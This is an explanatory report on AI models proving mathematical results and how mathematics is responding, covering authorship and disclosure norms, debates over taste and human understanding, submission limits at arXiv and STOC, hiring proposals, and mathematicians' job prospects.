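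There is no agreed way to credit a model's contribution to a paper. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reports that thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles that reserves credit for people. OpenAI publishes papers under its company name, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving mathematicians no credit for the parts of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did them by hand. They would get credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result. But standard tools change every few months, so a student could get no credit for a proof that would have deserved full credit when she started it a year earlier.

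It is easier to agree on disclosing AI use than on assigning credit for it. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should require detailed statements of AI use. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, wants a full methods section, because naming the model that proved three lemmas assigns credit but doesn't describe how the work was done. According to De Bie, Springer told the board of one of its journals that it would require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

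### Taste

If models find the proofs, the obvious task left for people is deciding what to prove. In June, Tao told IEEE Spectrum that he expected a "big mathematics" of large collaborations, in which models would do most of the technical work and people would claim the creative parts (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a conversation in March, Tao and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, likewise agreed that work at the frontier still depended on human judgement and on setting goals carefully (summarised in OpenAI, 2026). Torres describes guidance for doctoral students from a group of geometers, which starts from the principle that researchers must keep authority over which questions matter.

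The Erdős disproof is evidence against the view that models lack taste. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, wrote that if a person had submitted it, he would have accepted it for the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", according to The Decoder. The *Annals* is perhaps the field's most prestigious journal, and its editors reject many correct papers that aren't interesting enough, so Gowers was judging significance as well as correctness. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result produced autonomously by AI that excited him in itself. The model also used tools from a distant field, which looks like an exception to Baker's claim, made months later, that models are bad at connecting different subjects.

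Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, was less surprised by the result when he learned that it was a disproof, and even less surprised when he saw the construction. A disproof needs only a suitable set of examples, rather than an argument that covers every case. His reservation applies less to later results, since only 78 of the 372 in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples and the local smoothing proof is completely general.

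Gowers's verdict is still about the answer to a question that Erdős chose. Choosing problems well used to matter so much partly because a bad choice could waste years of a mathematician's time. At $100 to $1,000 an attempt, a company can try thousands of problems and keep the solutions that work, so it needs much less taste to find problems it can solve.

Some evidence suggests that knowing which problem to try still helps. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, users got its GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable to solve one of the same problems, the existence of "nonsofic" groups, in an ordinary chat. Zvi concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier is often just asking the right question. Anyone with a subscription could have asked it earlier, but the announcement also told users that the problem was solvable,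 which mathematicians seldom know in advance.

Models have also started to choose and pose some of the problems. Leech and colleagues used an AI's ranking of the 500 most important open problems, 90 of which OpenAI's release covered. Help with formulating problems stayed rare in the disclosures that Jin and colleagues counted, but the number of papers mentioning it rose from about eight in March to about 43 in the first 20 days of August. The disclosures don't show whether a model invented a conjecture or tidied the wording of someone else's, or whether the questions were good.

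In a February research roundup, Anthropic (2026) suggested that tests of AI would have to move from solving problems to choosing which ones to solve. Such a test would be slow, because a problem's importance can take decades to become clear. The value of Sogge's conjecture emerged over 35 years, as it connected questions about waves, needles and much else. A conjecture that a model poses today could seem dull and turn out to be central in 2050, or the reverse.

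In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published by Tao (2026) in September, 25 Fields medallists, including Duminil-Copin, accept that models can solve major problems in many fields. But they object that solving problems was always a proxy for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to guarantee new ideas, which mathematicians then simplified through years of talks and discussion until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also give students problems to build their skills, whether or not anyone needs the answer. If companies rush to announce solutions, mathematicians get the answers without the ideas or the training.

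This argument would hold even if a model had perfect taste. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, had already said that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding" when he welcomed the Leiden Declaration. Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 essay that makes much the same point.

Other mathematicians object to parts of it. Gowers didn't sign, and explained why on his blog. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, as when mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs. He thinks it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI produces, as it already did for some human proofs. The classification of finite simple groups supports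 his point, since people relied on it for years without any one of them understanding all of it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford writes that he wants to protect people's ability to explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved merely to preserve a familiar way of working.

### Papers, conferences and hiring

By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship. Jin and colleagues had found 24.1 per cent in August. Some of the rise could come from authors who were already using AI and had started to disclose it, especially as more editors asked.

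Papers now take much less time to write, but checking them is still slow. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to submitting two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported that they rose another 4 per cent in October, to 42,152. These figures cover physics, computer science and other fields as well as mathematics. The limit applies to each submitter, so three co-authors who take turns could still post six papers a month.

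STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set stricter rules for its 2027 meeting. Its committee believes AI has made it much easier to write about important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are published with the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper on video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The public list in November had 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number, so the risk of being seen to submit a weak paper evidently didn't deter many people. The video requirement may be more useful, because it tests whether an author understands the work.

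Counting papers has also become a worse way to choose whom to hire. In his November post *How Will We Judge?*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty. Hiring committees would consider all of a candidate's work from before July 2026, presumably because models could do less of it then, but at most three works from July onwards. They would also test how well the candidate understands these works. The limit would favour people who already have a record over students who are just starting.

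### Mathematicians' jobs

Juhász writes that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs. This doesn't show that jobs have been lost, and the official American count of mathematicians would barely change if they had, because it leaves out professors. Academic hiring also runs on a yearly cycle, so even if a department reacted at once to the proofs of October and November, the effect would first appear among people starting work in 2027.

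Teaching protects most university posts from proof-finding models. Universities get much of their income from tuition fees or government funding tied to student numbers, and mathematics departments teach engineers, economists and biologists as well as mathematics students. Suppose a department has 160 courses a year and each of its 40 mathematicians teaches four. It would still need all 40 if models proved every theorem on its research agenda, but only 36 if falling enrolment or software cut the number of courses by a tenth. Students learning calculus from chatbots therefore threaten these jobs more directly than models proving theorems.

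People on research-only contracts, mostly recent PhDs, have less protection. Grants usually pay for them, and a funder may ask why it should pay someone for three years to attempt a problem that a company might solve in an afternoon. Juhász notes that even before this, mathematicians often struggled to justify their work to funding agencies. If jobs do disappear, research-only jobs would probably go first, much as freelance translators lost work before staff translators did.

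In October, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics, committed $15 million to fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. That total includes access to models and computing, so less than $15 million will go to paying people. Torres points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund the standards mathematicians will use to judge the companies' products.
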